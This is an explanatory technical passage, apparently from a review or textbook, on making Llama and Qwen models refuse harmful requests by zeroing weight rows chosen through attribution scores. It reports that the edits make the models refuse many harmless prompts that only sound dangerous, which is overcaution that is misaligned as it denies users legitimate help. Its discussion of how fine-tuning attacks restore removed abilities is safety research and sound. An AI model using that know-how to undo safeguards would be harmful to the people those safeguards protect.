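To choose rows for the refusal edit, Eswar and colleagues scored a margin between tokens that begin a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", and tokens that begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure". They used 64 pairs of prompts, each with a harmful request and a similar harmless one. For each row, they kept the part of the score that favours compliance, ranked it against the other rows in its layer, and computed

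row score = rank on harmful prompts − rank on harmless prompts − λ · rank on general text.

The last term protects rows that matter for predicting Wikipedia text. Zeroing the rows with the highest scores should weaken compliance with harmful requests and leave most other behaviour unchanged.

The edits meant to make Llama 3.1 8B refuse hate and crime requests zeroed 2% of its rows, or about 27,500 rows at once. On 500 hateful requests not used in the scoring, the refusal rate rose from 0.49 to 0.81. On 500 crime requests, the edited model's refusal rate was 0.93. The sampling error on 500 prompts is at most about ±0.04.

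These rates are probably a little too high, because Eswar and colleagues appear to have chosen their settings using the same prompts they report results for. They tried 36 combinations of λ and group size and kept the one with the most refusals, subject to limits on perplexity and on refusals of harmless prompts. Neighbouring combinations that met the limits scored within about 0.1 to 0.2 of the best, so the effect doesn't depend on a single combination.

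### Matched random controls

Editing a random group of components shows how much of the effect would occur without using the scores to pick individual components. The random group should have the same number of components in each layer as the chosen one, because layers differ greatly in how much damage they can tolerate. In the perplexity test, zeroing a random 30% of all rows raised perplexity to 762,000. When Eswar and colleagues drew random rows but kept AttnLRP's number of rows per layer, perplexity was only 459, lower than the 830 from the rows selected by AttnLRP scores. The scores had identified layers that could lose many rows with little damage, but were no better than chance at selecting rows within those layers. Integrated gradients did help select rows within layers, with a perplexity of 98 against 1,301 for random rows matched by layer. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern for both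 scores.

The refusal edits with AttnLRP passed this test clearly. Eswar and colleagues drew three matched random groups for each type of request.

| Type of request | Rows zeroed | Refusal, chosen rows | Refusal, random rows (mean) | Refusal, random rows (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Crime | 2% | 0.93 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Adult content | 1% | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
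| Medical | 10% | 0.77 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Legal | 10% | 0.56 | 0.005 | 0.014 |

An edit's difference from the control can be larger than its improvement over the intact model. On hate, editing random groups lowered refusal from the intact model's 0.49 to 0.27. Refusal after editing the chosen rows was therefore 0.54 higher than the control but only 0.33 higher than the intact model. An editor should report both comparisons.

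The medical and legal results are the hardest to interpret, although they look strongest. Zeroing the chosen 10% of rows raised perplexity to between 40 and 50 and left the model unable to solve any GSM8K problems. If zeroing the random groups damaged the model at least as badly, a refusal rate near zero may only mean that the model rarely wrote a recognisable refusal.

Three draws are also few. If the chosen group were no different from a random one, it would still beat all m controls with probability

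1/(m + 1),

which is 1/4 for three controls. Getting this down to 1/20 takes 19 controls. Here, the wide margins and the agreement across five types of request make chance an unlikely explanation, but an edit with a smaller effect would need more draws.

### The cost to other abilities

The edits seemed to have few side effects on the harmless prompts that Eswar and colleagues had matched to the harmful ones, but harder tests showed larger ones. The edited Llama 3.1 8B refused fewer than 1% of the matched harmless prompts after either the hate or the crime edit, and its perplexity was only two to four points above the original model's.

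| Test | Intact model | Hate edit | Crime edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of hard harmless prompts | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Instruction following | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The hard harmless prompts come from OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,000 requests that sound dangerous but are not, such as chemistry questions with provocative wording. Every edit that used attribution scores raised the refusal rate on these prompts, from 0.30 to between 0.57 and 0.88. After the crime edit, the model refused them almost as often as it refused real requests for help with crimes. The edit seems to have done little to help the model distinguish harmful requests from ones that only sound harmful. Adding prompts of this kind to the reference examples might make the edit more selective.

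The loss in mathematics was also large. For hate and crime, edits based on attribution scores lowered GSM8K accuracy by 0.22 to 0.34, or 43% to 66% of the model's original accuracy. The penalty in the row score protects only the prediction of Wikipedia text, so it may not have protected the rows needed for arithmetic. Zeroing random groups, which made up at most 1% of the rows, lowered accuracy even more, by 0.43 for hate and 0.50 for crime. Some of the loss therefore comes from zeroing many rows, whichever rows they are, and selecting them by score reduced it.

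The damage an edit does depends on the model as well as on the group of components edited. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) held the data and the unlearning algorithms fixed and varied only the model. Models that stored unwanted and wanted knowledge more separately consistently gave better trade-offs with all three algorithms. If editing any reasonable group does too much damage, better attribution scores may not help.

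### Transfer to new data

New examples from the same collection share its style and gaps, so the next check uses a different collection. Eswar and colleagues used SorryBench, a set of harmful requests in 45 categories. After the AttnLRP edits, the refusal rate was 0.94 for hate and 0.86 for crime.

The chosen rows had a smaller advantage over random rows here. Random groups reached 0.78 and 0.84, so the advantage for crime was only two percentage points. The random groups were smaller than the chosen ones and not matched by layer. They also reduced GSM8K accuracy more, so the chosen rows still gave the better edit. But high refusal on the new crime prompts is weak evidence that scoring picked out the right rows.

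The test has two more limitations. The unedited model's refusal rate on SorryBench varies with the type of request, which implies that each edit was tested only on relevant questions. All the medical and legal rates are multiples of 0.1, which suggests about ten questions each. Also, a single classifier judged every answer, on both the old prompts and the new ones. It responds to typical refusal phrases, and Eswar and colleagues chose the rows by their effect on the first words of such phrases, so an edit that mainly made the model sound like it was refusing could pass both tests. They argue that the transfer to SorryBench makes this unlikely, but new prompts can't correct a weakness in the classifier. Checking the answers with a different kind of judge, or having people read a sample, would test this directly.

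### A second model

Attribution scores also often identified effective rows in other models, but which score worked best varied by model. The table gives the refusal rate after the best edit with each score.

| Model | Hate, AttnLRP | Hate, integrated gradients | Crime, AttnLRP | Crime, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
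| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

Across all five types of request, integrated gradients did better than AttnLRP in nine of the ten comparisons in the two smaller models, but in only five of the ten in the two larger ones. Eswar and colleagues link this difference to which layers contain each score's top rows. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top rows tend to be in late layers for AttnLRP and early layers for integrated gradients, while in Qwen3-8B they tend to be in early layers for both. An editor should therefore compare the scores again on each new model.

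The side effects changed too. After the hate and crime edits with AttnLRP, Qwen3-8B refused 99% and 100% of the hard harmless prompts, up from 60%, and it refused them more often than the harmful ones. The matched random controls cover only AttnLRP on Llama 3.1 8B, so the choice of layers may still explain much of the effect for the other models and scores.

### Sufficient, unique and necessary groups

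AttnLRP and integrated gradients both produced strong refusal, although they chose mostly different rows. Eswar and colleagues measured the overlap between their top 1% of rows as the number of shared rows divided by the number that appear in either list. It was between 3% and 6% in every model and for every type of request. If two lists of equal length share a fraction s of their rows, this measure equals

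s / (2 − s),

so each list shared about 6% to 11% of its rows with the other. Two random lists would share 1%.

Each group is sufficient for the edit, in that zeroing it makes the model refuse. This is a weaker property than being able to do a task with most other heads off, which the mathematics heads in Llama 3.1 8B could not do. Neither group is unique, since the other also works. No one has shown that either is necessary, meaning that every effective edit would have to include it. The few shared rows could still be necessary, and might even account for most of the effect. Zeroing only the shared rows, and then only the unshared ones, would settle that.

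Eswar and colleagues describe refusal as redundant because many different groups can produce it. But the ablations remove compliance with harmful requests, which mostly disappears when either group is off. This resembles the pair in which both are needed more than a pair of backups. Alternatively, the groups may act independently, and turning off either one may lower the margin enough to change the answer. Zeroing both groups together would help distinguish these explanations. The combined effect on the margin should be less than the sum of their separate effects if compliance needs both groups, and close to that sum if the groups act independently.

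Lists for related behaviours can overlap far more than lists from different scores. In Qwen3-8B, the AttnLRP lists for hate and crime shared 44.5% of their combined rows, or about 62% of each list. An edit aimed at one behaviour will probably affect the other.

### Unusual internal states

The edit might also change behaviour by pushing the network into states that no input would produce, rather than by removing the rows' normal function. Grant and colleagues found shifts into such states across a wide range of intervention methods.

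Eswar and colleagues reply that the top and bottom ablations zero the same number of rows, so any general disturbance cancels out in the validity gap. This works only if both ablations cause an equally large disturbance, which is doubtful when the rows lie in different layers or have outputs of different sizes. Their matched controls are a better answer, because editing random rows from the same layers did not produce refusal. The model's low perplexity after the hate and crime edits also shows that it was not simply broken. A stricter control would match the size of the change to the network's output, as Gong and colleagues did for the name movers in GPT-2 small.

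The objection matters less for editing a network than for explaining how the intact network works. The editor will use the altered network, so a reliable effect is useful whatever causes it. Explaining what normally determines whether the model complies requires more evidence, such as the same result when average values replace the zeros.

### Finding a behaviour and choosing where to edit it

It seems natural to edit a behaviour where the evidence suggests the network stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They located each fact with causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a sentence, restores the original MLP outputs around one layer, and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. They then used ROME to replace the fact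 with a false one at various layers, and measured success by

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

where p is the probability of the new answer.

At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%. This may be partly because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tested other variants, including erasing and amplifying facts. Tracing predicted success in a variant designed to resemble tracing, but the choice of layer still predicted it much better.

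Random controls do not fully solve this problem. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to these heads made the model more truthful, and did so far better than the same kind of edit on random heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). They then trained the best small edit they could find for each group. With this stronger edit, random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to training all the heads. Of 24 random heads trained one at a time, five matched training all the heads. A random control therefore shows that the chosen components matter for the kind of edit tested, but a different edit may not need them.

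Even knowing the true location may not help. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, controlled where two language models stored a set of invented facts:

1. Train the model on the facts it should keep, updating all its weights.
2. Train it on the facts it should later forget, updating only a random 10% of the vectors that MLP neurons write to the residual stream.
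3. Remove those facts by further training, updating either the same 10% or a different random 10%.

The two choices were compared using four unlearning methods and two measures of the balance between forgetting and retention. None of the 16 comparisons showed a significant difference (all p-values were above 0.3). The wrong vectors could compensate for what the right ones had stored.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) used a similar design and found that an edit's location may affect how long it lasts. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters to memorise personal details of invented people, confining the details about each group of people to a random 5% of the eligible weights. To test whether unlearning methods changed the right weights, they measured the probability that a weight holding the unwanted details would rank above one that did not. For email addresses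 in the smaller model, the best ordinary method suppressed the details well but scored 0.515, barely better than chance. A method given the right weights scored 0.915.

The difference showed up after further training on other people's details. Boglioni and colleagues asked the models about 100 forgotten people, 200 times each. The method that was given the right weights leaked the fewest email addresses, but the best ordinary method did just as well on phone and driver's licence numbers. The method given the right weights also used a different training objective from the others, so location may not explain all of its advantage. Applying the same objective to random weights, as Lee and colleagues did, would have separated the effect of location from that of the objective. Lee and colleagues did not test whether the facts came back, so the two sets of results are compatible.

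The kind of component edited may also matter. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2025) compared editing components chosen for their effect on the output with editing components chosen for their role in looking up a fact, and found starkly different results. The paper gives a plausible reason. An edit that only stops later layers from extracting a fact leaves the fact in the residual stream, where an attacker may find another way to read it.

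Most of these studies train new values into the chosen weights, which allows many more ways to reach the desired output than setting the weights to zero. This probably explains why zeroing random rows failed to produce refusal in Llama 3.1 8B, while trained edits to random heads could make a model truthful. The choice of components still matters a great deal in ablation, but a successful ablation does not show that the behaviour is located only in those components.

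### The return of removed abilities

An edit that passes every check can still fail when someone trains the model further. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) is an early study of this problem. *Gradient Routing* (2024) cites it among several studies in which fine-tuning on a tiny number of examples restored removed abilities. Backup components make this easier, because training only has to strengthen what remains. Zeroed weights can also become nonzero again unless the trainer keeps them fixed.

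Testing only a model's output can miss this weakness. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* that existing unlearning methods hardly changed the parameters that encode a concept and mostly suppressed their use. Ablating those parameters directly removed the knowledge and made the model less vulnerable to attack. Ablating the right parameters may therefore be more durable than ordinary fine-tuning.

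*Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) uses attribution scores to choose which weights to edit so that a removed capability is harder to restore. Computing the scores for Qwen3-8B takes about 14 minutes, using activation patching on 128 pairs of contrasting prompts. The edit delayed the capability's return even when an attacker could fine-tune the model on examples from the same field. A delay is useful if it makes an attack take more resources, but it does not make the removal permanent.

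A developer who plans ahead can avoid searching for the right components. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reserves some parameters for unwanted knowledge before training begins. Examples of that knowledge update only the reserved parameters. On other examples, the model runs with the reserved parameters set to zero, so it learns to work without them. After training, the developer permanently sets them to zero. The method requires labeling the unwanted material in advance and controlling the original training, so it can't be used on an existing model.

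Even harmless training can make an old set of scores unreliable. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) examines models that researchers keep training after locating components only once. Gradient-based methods were better at finding some of the components that would matter later, but the safest course is to score the components again after each round of training. Eswar and colleagues recommend standard recovery training before deploying a refusal edit. That training could restore some of the lost mathematical ability, but it could also restore compliance with harmful requests, so the editor would have to repeat the checks afterwards.

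### Diagnosing a failed edit

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The scores are stable, but zeroing the lowest-ranked components ruins the model | The score measures size or activity instead of effect | Ablate equal numbers of top-ranked and bottom-ranked components |
| The effect is much weaker on new examples | Some components ranked high by luck | Measure single and joint effects again on the same new examples |
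| The behaviour survives although the scores hold up on new examples | Backup components take over | Score the remaining components with the group off |
| Random groups from the same layers work as well | The layers matter more than the components within them | Draw at least 19 matched groups, then try another score |
| Perplexity is normal, but reasoning gets worse | The group includes components that reasoning needs | Test each important skill and add it to the reference examples |
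| The model refuses harmless requests that sound harmful | The reference examples were too easy | Add hard harmless prompts to the reference examples |
| The edit works on one set of prompts but not another | The group depends on wording or on the judge | Use new prompts, a second judge and new random controls |
| The edit fails on a second model | The best score or group size differs between models | Compare several scores and sizes on that model |
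| Two very different groups work equally well | The behaviour needs both, or either lowers the margin enough | Ablate the shared rows, the unshared rows and both groups |
| The behaviour returns after fine-tuning | Other components took over, or zeroed weights grew back | Fine-tune on a few examples with the zeroed weights fixed, then free |
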